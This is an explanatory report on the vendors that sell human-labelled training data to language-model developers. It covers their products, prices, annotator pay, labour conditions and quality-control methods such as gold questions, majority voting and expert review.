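# Expert and low-cost data labelling for language models: price, quality control and audits

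## What do data-labelling vendors sell to makers of language models?

Data labelling is paid human work that produces examples for a machine-learning system to learn from, such as the name of the object in a photograph or a judgement of which of two answers is better. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do part of this work with their own staff and buy much of the rest from vendors. Vendors recruit annotators, assign them tasks, check the results and deliver a data set or, more recently, a piece of software. An annotator is anyone, from a student to a surgeon, who is paid to write or judge training data. Both sides keep most contracts secret, so public knowledge of the trade comes largely from vendors' announcements, financial documents obtained by reporters, and investors' profiles of the firms.

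Language models start with pre-training, in which they learn, without annotators, to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. A pre-trained model can continue any passage but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because web pages often list questions together. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and do tasks. Developers usually run post-training in stages, and vendors sell material for each stage.

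### Four products

Suppose an online shop wants a model to answer its customers. A customer writes that a kettle bought 40 days ago arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The shop accepts ordinary returns for 30 days but refunds items damaged in delivery for up to 60 days.

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. For example, an annotator might read a shop's refund policy and reply to a customer whose kettle arrived damaged, "I'm sorry about the kettle. We refund delivery damage for 60 days, so you are in time. Please send a photo." Training on these pairs of questions and answers, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to give similar answers to similar questions. Demonstrations are slow to write, and a good one requires someone who knows the answer and can express it well.

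Comparing answers takes less effort than writing them. For a preference label, the model produces two replies and the annotator picks the better one, sometimes noting how much better it is. For example, one reply might misread a shop's policy and courteously refuse a refund because 30 days have passed, while the other correctly grants it in a curt sentence. The annotator marks the curt one as much better. The developer uses many such labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It uses a limited number of human judgments to score far more answers, which no person reads, so the annotators'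 mistakes affect those scores too. If the annotators had preferred the courteous refusal, the reward model would have learned to score courtesy above a correct reading of the policy.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. An answer about the kettle might earn four points for applying the 60-day rule and two for asking for a photo, and lose three for promising a replacement that the shop does not stock. A person can apply the list, but so can another language model, which makes scoring cheap. Kim, in *Mercor*, a February 2026 profile of the vendor of that name, adds that a rubric has the advantage of allowing partial credit, which a plain pass or fail does not. Professional rubrics are much longer. Mercor's first APEX benchmark, a test of models on banking, consulting, law and medicine, had 200 cases that would each take a professional between one and eight hours, with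 an average of 29 criteria per case. In ACE, Mercor's test of consumer tasks, one criterion checks whether the answer meets the user's main need, and an answer that fails it gets no points for the rest, so a model cannot build up a score on trivia.

A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader, in which a model learns by trial and error. The model maker receives something closer to software than to a set of labels. For the shop, a vendor would build a mock help desk with the customer's ticket, the order record, the policy document and a working refund button. The model opens files and presses buttons as an employee would. At the end, a program checks whether the order database shows exactly one refund, for the right sum, on the right order, and training strengthens the sequences of actions that pass. Kim describes a fuller version, with customer histories,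 escalation procedures and graders for accuracy, response time and compliance with policy. Building an environment still takes people who know what an ordinary day's tickets look like and what counts as handling one well.

### Bulk labels and expert judgments

Almost any careful reader could judge the two replies about the kettle, but few people could judge two replies that proposed different diagnoses for a patient with chest pain. Both judgments would be sold as preference labels, but the buyer would need a different supplier for the medical one.

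Commodity annotation firms sell simple labels that most people could provide, and they compete mainly on price and volume. Expert vendors sell training data made by screened specialists or skilled writers, usually to a few large AI developers. Expertise does not have to come from a degree. For example, writing a good short story for a model to learn from takes a skilled writer, and a doctorate would not help much.

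The distinction also affects how anyone can tell whether a label is right. Inter-annotator agreement is how often people who label the same item give the same label. Two people who chose between two options by flipping coins would match about half the time, so researchers often count only the agreement beyond chance. Label noise means labels that differ from what a careful, competent judge would give. High agreement is decent evidence of low noise when most of the labellers are competent, but a group that lacks the competence to judge the item can agree on the wrong answer.

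GoEmotions, a Google collection of Reddit comments labelled by emotion, shows how annotators can agree on a wrong label. Google had sent the comments to workers in India. In 2022 the vendor Surge AI relabelled the collection and judged 30% of the original labels severely wrong, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture investor. The comment "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" had been labelled "love". Two annotators who both missed the sarcasm would agree on that label. Surge sells labelling meant to avoid such errors, so it has an interest in the 30% figure, but the example is hard to dispute. Labelling the comment correctly required familiarity with American internet culture, which no degree certifies.

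Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake AI, Turing and micro1 are towards the expert end of the market. All but Surge came out of recruitment, and they brought a supply of people with credentials. Handshake started in 2014 as a job site for students, Turing in 2018 as a service that matched companies with software engineers, micro1 in 2022 as an automated recruiter, and Mercor in 2023 as a hiring platform. Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 to sell labelled data, after years of work on content moderation and recommendation systems at large technology companies. Appen, Sama and TELUS Digital are towards the commodity end. Kim describes Appen as offering volume without expertise. Sama built its business on image labelling by staff in East Africa, and TELUS Digital is the outsourcing arm of a Canadian telecommunications group.

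These placings describe each firm's main business, but several firms work across much of the range. Scale AI built Remotasks for computer vision and Outlier for language models. Surge hires through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation, whose website does not mention the parent company. According to Contrary Research, DataAnnotation's workforce of more than a million people in 50 countries includes both specialists and generalists, and it advertises for both. Mercor's work is also mixed. Kim notes that demonstrations range from full legal analyses by lawyers to summaries that require no credentials. A customer who buys from an expert vendor therefore cannot assume that an expert made a given label.

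Vendors' headcounts are weak evidence on this point. Foody (2026), Mercor's co-founder and co-chief executive, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in the company's network were "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Kim put Mercor's active contractors at just over 30,000 in October 2025. Even if Mercor had paid out all $614 million of its gross revenue from the first half of 2026, five million people would have earned about $120 each. The five million figure is probably a count of people Mercor could call on rather than people at work.

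### From image tags to simulated workplaces

Vendors' older business was labelling images for developers of computer vision, including self-driving cars. Most adults could do tasks such as marking pedestrians. Large language models learn from raw text in pre-training, which reduced developers' reliance on big labelled data sets, but developers still needed people. Contrary Research dates the next phase to 2022–2024, when demand grew for demonstrations, preference labels on chat answers, and annotators who could read and judge a long answer.

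Since 2024 the growth has been in agents, models that carry out a task in many steps instead of answering a single question. A label on one reply is of limited use for training an agent, because the mistake may be in step 14 of 30. Surge had set up an internal organisation for reinforcement learning (RL) environments by September 2025, and by August 2026 it was marketing them as its biggest product. Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in one year.

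虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), which draws on an interview with Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, helps explain why this work needs specialists. It argues that software agents advanced quickly because programmers had already left a public record of their work and because a computer can check whether code runs. Most occupations have neither advantage. No public archive records the well data, old files and specialist software that a petroleum engineer uses, or the decisions that follow from them. To create such a record, Handshake has to find people who have done the job, reproduce their files and tools, and have them write tasks with checkable results and scoring criteria. Lord compared this to experts working inside a video game. Vendors therefore tend to supply the rubric and the environment together, with the rubric covering whatever a program cannot check outright.

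This shift has brought in competitors that never ran a labelling business. Contrary Research names Prime Intellect and Mechanize, which build environments directly. Prime Intellect has reported over $100 million in annualized revenue. Ooak, a Paris company that licenses corporate data and builds simulated offices, has reported the same milestone (Shao, 2026, *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*). The recruiters have entered the market through acquisitions. In July 2026 Mercor acquired Deeptune, a New York startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on.

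### Large revenues, few customers

Most of the figures below come from Contrary Research, but Mercor's newest figures come from the company. Foody announced the valuation, and *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) relayed Foody's statement that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June.

| Firm | Latest revenue figure | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Over $2 billion annualized, June 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
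| Surge AI | $1.2 billion in 2024, nothing newer published | $24 billion, a Forbes estimate of September 2025 |
| Handshake AI | About $1 billion annualized, 2026 | $3.5 billion for the whole company, January 2022 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | $29 billion, June 2025 |
| micro1 | $500 million annualized, August 2026 | $500 million, September 2025 |
| Turing | About $300 million annualized | $2.2 billion, March 2025 |

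The revenue figures in these rows are not directly comparable. Annualized revenue is usually one recent month multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing firm it is higher than what the firm earned over the past year. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published by The Information, draws on financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, or about $102 million a month, whereas $2 billion a year implies about $167 million for June. Both figures can be true if revenue grew over those six months. Gross revenue also includes the money that a vendor passes on to its annotators, as Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* points out, and that money is most of the total. For Handshake, The Information cited two people familiar with the finances and reported nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue in April 2026, up from $550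 million in January. Lord gave about the same figure at the end of August as The Information had reported for April, so either growth had slowed sharply or Lord was using a different measure.

Estimates of the whole market are even less reliable. Contrary Research cites one that values data labelling at $2.6 billion in 2026, which is less than Mercor and Handshake alone would bring in over a year at their current rates. Contrary's own estimate is $35 billion to $70 billion. It assumes that half of the roughly $700 billion that five large American technology companies are investing this year goes on computing, and that spending on data equals 10% to 20% of that half. The 10% to 20% figure comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data.

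The vendors have few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta paid Surge $150 million in 2024, an eighth of Surge's revenue that year, and Surge's contract with Google grew to more than $100 million a year. Contrary Research reports that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American labelling firms.

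The big developers typically buy from several vendors at once, so they can move work between them quickly. OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 but kept buying from Mercor and Invisible Technologies. Cohere, a Canadian model developer and one of Surge's earliest customers, had taken its annotation in-house two years earlier. Scale suffered the largest loss. After Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts, according to Contrary Research. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among the labs that Scale's frontier data team serves, so some of that work may have continued or resumed. Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team in December 2026 but said it was still investing in the business.

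Vendors are looking for buyers other than the makers of language models. Scale has turned towards companies and governments. Mercor now offers to test and train models on a customer's own workflows, and it forecasts that makers of foundation models will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Mercor was raising money when it made this forecast. For the share to fall that far from 91%, it would have to build a business with other customers that is larger than its business with model makers.

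## How much more do expert vendors charge, and who gets the money?

Published estimates of Surge AI's prices range from 50% more than its rivals charge to ten times as much. Much of the extra probably goes to annotators, because Surge also pays far more per hour than most labelling firms do. People use "price" to mean what the customer pays the vendor, what the vendor pays annotators, or what the vendor keeps, which has to cover its own recruiters, engineers and offices before it makes a profit. A job advertisement offering a lawyer $300 an hour gives only the annotator's pay, and a report that Meta spent $150 million with Surge gives only the customer's bill, so neither shows how much the vendor keeps.

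### Labels, hours, items and contracts

Vendors charge by the label, hour, finished item or contract. Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to write a legal question with a rubric of 30 criteria, a second lawyer takes an hour to check it, and both earn $150 an hour. A vendor that pays two thirds of its revenue to experts would pay the lawyers $750 and charge the customer $1,125. That is $225 per hour of work, $37.50 per criterion or $1.125 million for a contract of 1,000 such items. These are all prices for the same work, so comparing vendors' quotes requires knowing the unit and how long the work takes.

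The billing unit also determines who pays for slow work. If the customer pays by the hour, an annotator who takes twice as long doubles the bill. If the customer pays by the label, the bill stays the same, but annotators who are also paid by the label have a reason to rush. Surge charges a fee for each project, according to Contrary Research. It publishes no price list, though some sellers publish prices for simple labels.

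### List prices for simple labels

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, runs a labelling service called SageMaker Ground Truth. The customer pays a fee for each object that people review, such as an image or a document, and pays separately for the labour, according to *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing*. The labour can come from an outside vendor, which sets its own price per label, or from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where members of the public do small online tasks.

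Mechanical Turk customers choose the workers' pay from a fixed list of prices. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists 1.2 cents to $1.20 a task for sorting text or images. Drawing a box around an object starts at 3.6 cents, and tracing objects pixel by pixel starts at 84 cents. AWS advises customers to offer more for tasks that take longer. At the lowest rate, a worker would have to finish 500 tasks an hour, or about one every seven seconds, to earn $6.

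AWS's price page for Amazon Augmented AI, a service for checking the output of models, gives an example of how a customer's payment is split between the workers and AWS. A company sends 200,000 pages a month for review, and three Mechanical Turk workers read each page for 1.2 cents apiece. The workers receive $7,200 in total. AWS charges 3 cents a page for the first 100,000 pages and 2 cents a page for the rest, or $5,000. The customer therefore pays $12,200, about 6 cents a page, and 59% of it goes to the workers. If one worker read each page instead of three, AWS's fee would be the same and the workers' share would fall to 32%, though each worker would still earn 1.2 cents a page. The workers' share therefore depends on how a service sets its fees as well as on how much it pays them.

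AWS also lets customers use their own staff to judge language models' answers, and charges 21 cents per completed task even though it supplies no labour. It lists no price for evaluations by experts that AWS manages, and quotes each customer privately.

Preference labels cost more than image tags because annotators have more to read. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), a study of training methods, reports spending $720 on 2,000 comparisons from Mechanical Turk, or 36 cents each. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports 6.3 yuan for each pair of answers, with three annotators on every pair, or about 30 cents per judgment at the exchange rate of the time. Google Cloud's list price in 2023 was 9 to 13 cents per 50 words, from which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 67 cents for one comparison with 304 words to read. That estimate excludes the cost of training the annotators.

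All three papers priced human labels to compare them with labels from a language model. The 2023 estimate for an AI label was 6 cents. A year later, *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* reported buying about 50,000 comparisons from ChatGPT for $100, or a fifth of a cent each. A model's labels therefore cost a hundredth or less of what firms charge for simple judgments, which gives those firms a strong reason to move towards work that a model cannot yet do.

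### Prices for skilled judgment

Most information about expert vendors' prices comes from people who have bought from them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who bought preference data while at the AI company Hugging Face, gives the most detail. Lambert (2025) says in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one human preference label costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, which would buy 500,000 labels at $1 or 50,000 at $10.

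Even $10 buys little of a specialist's time. If the vendor passes on two thirds, the annotator gets $6.67, which pays for four minutes at $100 an hour or 16 minutes at $25 an hour. A careful generalist can compare two long answers in 16 minutes. But if a doctor earning $100 an hour needed half an hour to weigh two diagnoses, the customer would pay $75 at the same split. Lambert's range therefore seems to describe generalists' judgments and quick expert ones, and a difficult expert label can cost several times more.

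The best-known estimate for a whole model concerns Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Meta reported buying more than a million comparisons for it. *Alignment-as-a-service*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimates that they cost $6 million to $10 million, or somewhat less than $6 to $10 each. Lambert and others calculated this by multiplying the number of comparisons by the price per comparison in known public contracts. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, gives $8 million, but it cites another post in the same newsletter, so it is not an independent estimate. Meta may well have paid less, because very large buyers can usually negotiate.

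Prices for demonstrations vary even more. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* draws on a price quotation from Scale AI in which basic instructions are fairly cheap and a scientific report is extremely expensive. Post-training data for one model can cost more than $10 million. According to the post, vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so a trial order can be cheaper than the work that follows. Buyers also never use some of the data they pay for, which raises the effective price of the rest. A customer who pays $10 a label and discards a third of the labels has paid $15 for each one it keeps. Lambert thinks it likely that data worth millions of dollars never reaches a final model.

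### Surge's premium

Contrary Research claims that Surge charges from 50% to ten times more than competitors. It does not name the competitors or the products, and there is no price list to check the range against. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025), a summary of a business broadcast, reports that Surge bills two to five times as much as Scale, but cites no contract. Both sources agree that Surge charges considerably more, and Contrary's wide range suggests that the premium varies widely by product and competitor.

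Higher wages could account for most of the premium. According to Contrary Research, most data-labelling competitors use workers in poorer countries who earn about $5 an hour. In August 2026, Surge's subsidiary DataAnnotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for generalists and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists. A vendor that pays generalists five to ten times as much would have to charge roughly five to ten times as much for their work to keep the same percentage of the price. The premium over another expert vendor, which has to recruit the same doctors and lawyers, is probably closer to the bottom of Contrary's range.

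Instead of competing on price, Surge pitches to the data scientists who will use the labels, hoping they will recognise better work and pay for it. The extra money can also go to things other than annotators' time, such as more checking.

### What platforms advertise to annotators

Pay is easier to observe than prices, because vendors have to advertise it. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects rates from the public job boards of annotation platforms. On 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median rate was $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners, the lowest-paying platform. This 12.5-fold gap was the widest for any kind of work open to US residents. Across the ten kinds of work it compared, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying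 one.

When the survey includes roles in all countries, not just those open to US residents, the lowest median in law, medicine and finance drops to $12, at Welo Data, and the gap doubles to 25 times. The gap is partly because the two firms hire in different countries.

The survey also breaks the rates down by field:

| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
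| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

These rows cast some doubt on Surge's $300 figure. No platform has a median above $180 in law, medicine or finance, and the median of a combined group cannot exceed the highest median among its parts. The $300 must therefore depend on roles that the field comparison sorts elsewhere or leaves out, perhaps a few listings in narrow specialties. It is also twice the top rate that DataAnnotation advertised for specialists in August. The 4.35 figure is a better guide to how much the choice of platform matters, because it summarises ten kinds of work.

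Expert vendors do not always offer the highest pay. In red-teaming, where annotators try to provoke a model into harmful answers, Mercor had the lowest median offer for US residents, at $50, and AfterQuery the highest, at $150. Platforms may also be hiring for quite different jobs under the same heading. Listings for a hospital consultant and a billing clerk could both count as medical work, so it is unclear from the survey whether a platform pays more for the same person or recruits a more senior one.

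PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg reporting, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

Customers pay more than the advertised rate because the vendor adds its own share and may charge for a second person to check the work. Annotators can earn less than that rate, since "up to $400" is a maximum and they may spend unpaid time taking entry tests or waiting for tasks. Most are independent contractors with no guarantee of hours. For example, a lawyer who spends two unpaid hours on tests and gets three hours of work at $300 an hour before the project ends earns $900 for five hours, or $180 an hour. Contrary Research notes that contractors bear the risk when tasks run out and have little recourse. In a lawsuit pending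 in May 2025, workers accused Surge of wrongly classifying them as contractors, which their lawyers called "wage theft on a massive scale".

Mercor's accounts allow a rough estimate of what its contractors actually earn. If it passed on two thirds of its $614 million gross revenue in the first half of 2026, contractors received about $410 million. Split among the roughly 30,000 contractors Kim counted in October 2025, that is about $13,600 each over six months, or five hours a week at $100 an hour. The number of contractors has probably grown along with revenue, which would lower the average, and some people surely earn far more than others. For most annotators this looks like a side income, whatever the hourly rate.

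### What Mercor keeps

The experts' two-thirds share comes from documents that The Information obtained, as 茄子 summarises them. Mercor's split is the best documented of any expert vendor's. For every $100 that an expert earns, Mercor bills the customer about $150 and keeps about $50. That $50 is half of the expert's pay and a third of the customer's bill, so a "50% markup" and a "33% margin" can describe the same deal. The split is an average over all of Mercor's work, and individual contracts may differ widely.

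The documents also give Mercor's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, which are mainly payments to contractors. It was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractor pay made up all of those direct costs, customers paid about $137 for every $100 that went to experts in the first period and about $150 in the second. The margin alone does not show whether Mercor raised its prices, negotiated lower pay or sold more of its higher-margin products.

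Mercor expects its gross margin to rise to 46% next year and 56% in 2030. On hourly work alone, a 56% margin would mean billing about $227 for each $100 of expert pay. Customers who can get the same experts from Handshake or Surge would probably not accept that. A vendor could more plausibly reach that margin by licensing a finished data set or simulated workplace to several customers, because it can sell an hour of a surgeon's work only once. Surge already sells ready-made data sets alongside its custom work. But model makers have reason to resist, because a data set gives them no advantage over a rival that also has it. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a buyer should first demand that the vendor sell none of the buyer's prompts to other customers.

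Lambert has also argued in Interconnects that vendors will struggle to widen their margins at all. He says vendors cannot lock contractors in, so when experts become scarce, more of the extra revenue will go to the experts than to the vendor. On that view, vendors would not approach the margins above 50% that the chip maker Nvidia earns, whereas Mercor forecasts 56% for 2030. The rise from 27% to 33% is some evidence for Mercor's view, but 33% is still far below 56%, and Mercor made the forecast while it was raising money.

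The share of revenue that Surge pays its contractors is unknown. TBPN Digest gives a hypothetical $1,000 contract in which contractors receive $800. At that 20% share, Surge would have kept $240 million of its $1.2 billion revenue in 2024, and at Mercor's current share it would have kept $400 million. Surge has reportedly been profitable almost from the start without outside investors, so the share it keeps must cover its other costs. Its high prices do not show that it keeps a larger percentage than Mercor.

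### OpenAI's contract with Sama

The best-documented example of how a low-cost vendor and its workers split the money is several years old. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI hired Sama, a commodity annotation firm, to have people in Kenya label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a filter to detect such text. Perrigo (2023) revealed the workers' pay in a TIME magazine investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. The contract was worth $200,000, and OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home, according to passages of the investigation that appear in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*.

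At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 would pay for 16,000 hours of labelling, or about eight people working full time for a year. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, because of its effect on the workers. OpenAI may therefore not have paid the full sum.

The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11% to 16% of OpenAI's rate, according to *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, Columbia Journalism Review's interview with Perrigo. A Sama spokesperson gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, the top of which would be 30% of OpenAI's rate. Even 30% is less than half of the two-thirds share that Mercor pays out.

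The comparison exaggerates the difference in what the two vendors keep. The low figures for Sama are wages after tax, as BigDATAwire notes, while the figures for Mercor's contractors are before tax. Sama's labellers were employees, so the $12.50 also had to cover employment costs, supervision and workplaces. Mercor's contractors work from home and pay many of these costs themselves.

Fixed costs are also a larger share of a low price. If supervision and office space cost $3 for each hour of labelling, they would take up 24% of a $12.50 hourly rate but 2% of a $150 rate. A firm that sells cheap labour can therefore pay its labellers a much smaller share of its price than an expert vendor does without making more profit. Sama's profit on the OpenAI contract is not public. But if Sama had paid its labellers two thirds of OpenAI's rate, they would have earned about $8.30 an hour before tax, at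 least four times what Perrigo found they took home.

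## How does each kind of vendor choose its workers and check their work?

Part of a label's price covers finding someone who can do the work and checking the result. A commodity annotation firm can let almost anyone compare the two replies about the kettle, and it can use statistics to filter out careless work. An expert vendor has to find a lawyer for the four-hour legal question and its 30-criterion rubric, then pay another lawyer to read the result. Vendors publish little about either process, so most public detail comes from workers' accounts and leaked documents.

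### Gold questions and majority votes

At a commodity firm, an annotator typically signs up online, reads the instructions and takes a short test. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary of an investigation by the news site The Verge, describes automated systems at Remotasks, Surge AI and Centaur Labs that test annotators, train them and monitor their performance. This preparation can cost the firm little. Scale's Outlier platform mostly does not pay for time in training and meetings, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors.

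The firm then hides gold questions, items whose answers it already knows, among the ordinary work. For the kettle task, a gold question could be a pair in which one reply plainly misreads the refund policy. If each newcomer must answer at least nine of ten gold questions correctly, an annotator who is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing, and one who is right 95% of the time has about a 91% chance.

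How well the test works depends on who applies. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 900 are weak and answer correctly 70% of the time, while 100 are strong and answer correctly 95% of the time. About 134 weak applicants and 91 strong ones pass, so most of the people the firm admits are weak. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 18, only about 32 weak applicants pass, along with 92 strong ones. The longer test costs more because the firm pays for more labels it already has. Even a good test works badly if people can open new accounts and retake it. Someone with a 15% chance of passing each time has about a 55% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

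Gold questions show how reliable an annotator is, but any one label could still be wrong, so firms often give the same item to several annotators and deliver the majority's answer. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time (all three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1%). Five such annotators raise this to 84%. Matching one annotator who is right 95% of the time takes 15 such annotators, so a firm could pay the better annotator 15 times as much per label without spending more.

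A firm can get more accurate labels from the same votes by keeping a trust score for each annotator, based on gold questions and agreement with others. Suppose two annotators who are right 70% of the time choose one kettle reply, and one who is right 95% of the time chooses the other. If the two replies were equally likely to be better before the vote, the more reliable annotator is right in 78% of such disagreements, even though a simple majority would pick the other reply. The firm can also use the scores to decide who keeps getting work.

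Before delivery, software can reject labels that an annotator made implausibly fast, and a language model can label the same pair and send disagreements to a person. Annotators may not know which check they failed. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reports that low-paid data workers do not know whether humans or AI agents assess their work and have few rights to appeal. If the firm has recorded the wrong answer to a gold question, annotators who answer it correctly may lose work.

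### Why these methods do not carry over to expert work

Voting removes mistakes that annotators make separately, such as lapses of attention, but leaves the ones they share. Suppose two replies propose different diagnoses for a patient with chest pain, and the wrong one sounds more convincing. People without medical training might pick the right one 40% of the time. Adding annotators would then make the answer worse, because a majority of three would be right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

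Voting also gives limited protection against people who do not try. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies said they either chose between responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. But it could if only a few people rate each item. Three annotators who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97% of the time. If one of them clicks at random, that falls to 90%. If one always picks the wrong answer, it falls to 81%, which is below the 90% a single honest annotator would achieve.

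Gold questions become expensive when each item takes hours. Ten legal tasks of four hours each, at $150 an hour, would cost $6,000 for every lawyer tested. The vendor would also need agreed correct answers, which many legal problems do not have. Voting has a similar difficulty, because three lawyers asked to write a question will write three different ones. A vendor could have them vote on each criterion of a finished 30-criterion rubric, but the votes would not add a criterion that the author forgot.

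### Finding the experts

Expert vendors therefore rely more on screening applicants. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that Mercor's applicants first have a video interview with an AI system, and that the company says it asks a small percentage to share their screens and show their work. Contrary Research reports that Mercor had helped companies evaluate more than 468,000 applicants by February 2025. Interviewing that many people for 20 minutes each would take human recruiters 156,000 hours.

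Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a 2026 feature in The Verge, reposted as *你可能會是下個目標*. One of them, a former content marketer he calls Katya, spoke on camera to an AI interviewer that asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, provided she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics.

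Other platforms use long entry tests. *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), a screenwriter's account of eight months of AI training work, describes ten applications and 20 unpaid hours of tests before a first contract. In one interview, an AI recruiter asked Fowler to assess a couple of AI-written paragraphs about a soldier in the trenches. This was probably a better test than checking for an English degree, because judging prose was close to the job itself. But an AI recruiter may choose the wrong people if it mistakes confident criticism for good criticism.

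Vendors also recruit many more people than they have work for. Between mid-March and mid-July 2025, the platform Mindrift advertised more than 5,770 gigs, and the Pulitzer Center (2025) found that many of its workers went weeks or months without tasks after onboarding. Idle contractors cost a vendor almost nothing, so it can keep a long list of people with degrees and start a project quickly.

A vendor's long list of qualified recruits does not show who did a particular task. Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* cites an investigation of Scale's workforce by the Kenyan news outlet Africa Uncensored, which reported that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while people on minimal wages kept doing the work.

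### Reviewing expert work

Once a lawyer has written the legal question and its rubric, the vendor usually sends them to a reviewer. Dzieza describes this on Katya's project, where each task took several hours and then went to other workers for further review. Suppose one item in five has a serious error and a reviewer catches half of them. One review leaves errors in 10% of items, and a second leaves them in 5% if it catches half of what the first missed. If both reviewers lack the same specialist knowledge, the second may find very little. A one-hour review adds 25% to the four hours of writing, whereas having three lawyers write separate versions would add 200%.

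Vendors and their customers can also design tasks to make mistakes easier to see. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors improve ChatGPT's replies. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. The summary lets a reviewer see whether a strange rating came from misreading the request or misjudging the answers.

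Reviewers need checking too. Fowler reports that reviewers on a video-captioning project scored annotators' work from 1 to 5, and most people seemed to get about 2. The reviewers' corrections included changing "red" to "maroon" and "grunt" to "grunting". Managers recruited reviewers from the highest-scoring annotators and, according to one colleague, paid them nothing extra. On another project, managers wanted annotators to justify their ratings by copying the guidelines word for word. Fowler was angry at these employers, and other projects may have had better reviewers. But a vendor that promotes the people who follow its guidelines most closely may end up with reviewers who enforce the guidelines well but are bad at noticing mistakes in them.

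A language model can help with parts of the review, such as checking whether a rubric's points add up, whether two criteria repeat each other and whether a quoted passage appears in the source document. It is less useful for judging the legal answer, because model makers often want tasks that their models fail. Dzieza describes workers whose job is to write such "stumpers". If an AI checker's answer differs from the lawyer's, the checker may be making the mistake that the customer paid the lawyer to correct, so a person has to resolve the difference.

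Mercor also monitors how its contractors work. A program called Insightful tracked one contractor, a reality-television producer, to the second, and pinged him if he didn't type for a few minutes. Mercor could dock his pay for time the program classed as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to record hours accurately and stop people from using AI. But the producer was so afraid of being dismissed that he switched the program off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he went over the target time. If Mercor uses these records to set its next deadline, it will underestimate how long careful work takes.

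Surge gives its annotators even less information when it drops them. Dzieza reports that workers on DataAnnotation often discover that Surge has dismissed them when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". An annotator who never learns what was wrong cannot correct it, although giving no reasons makes it harder for cheats to learn what the vendor looks for.

### Scale's "Bulba Experts"

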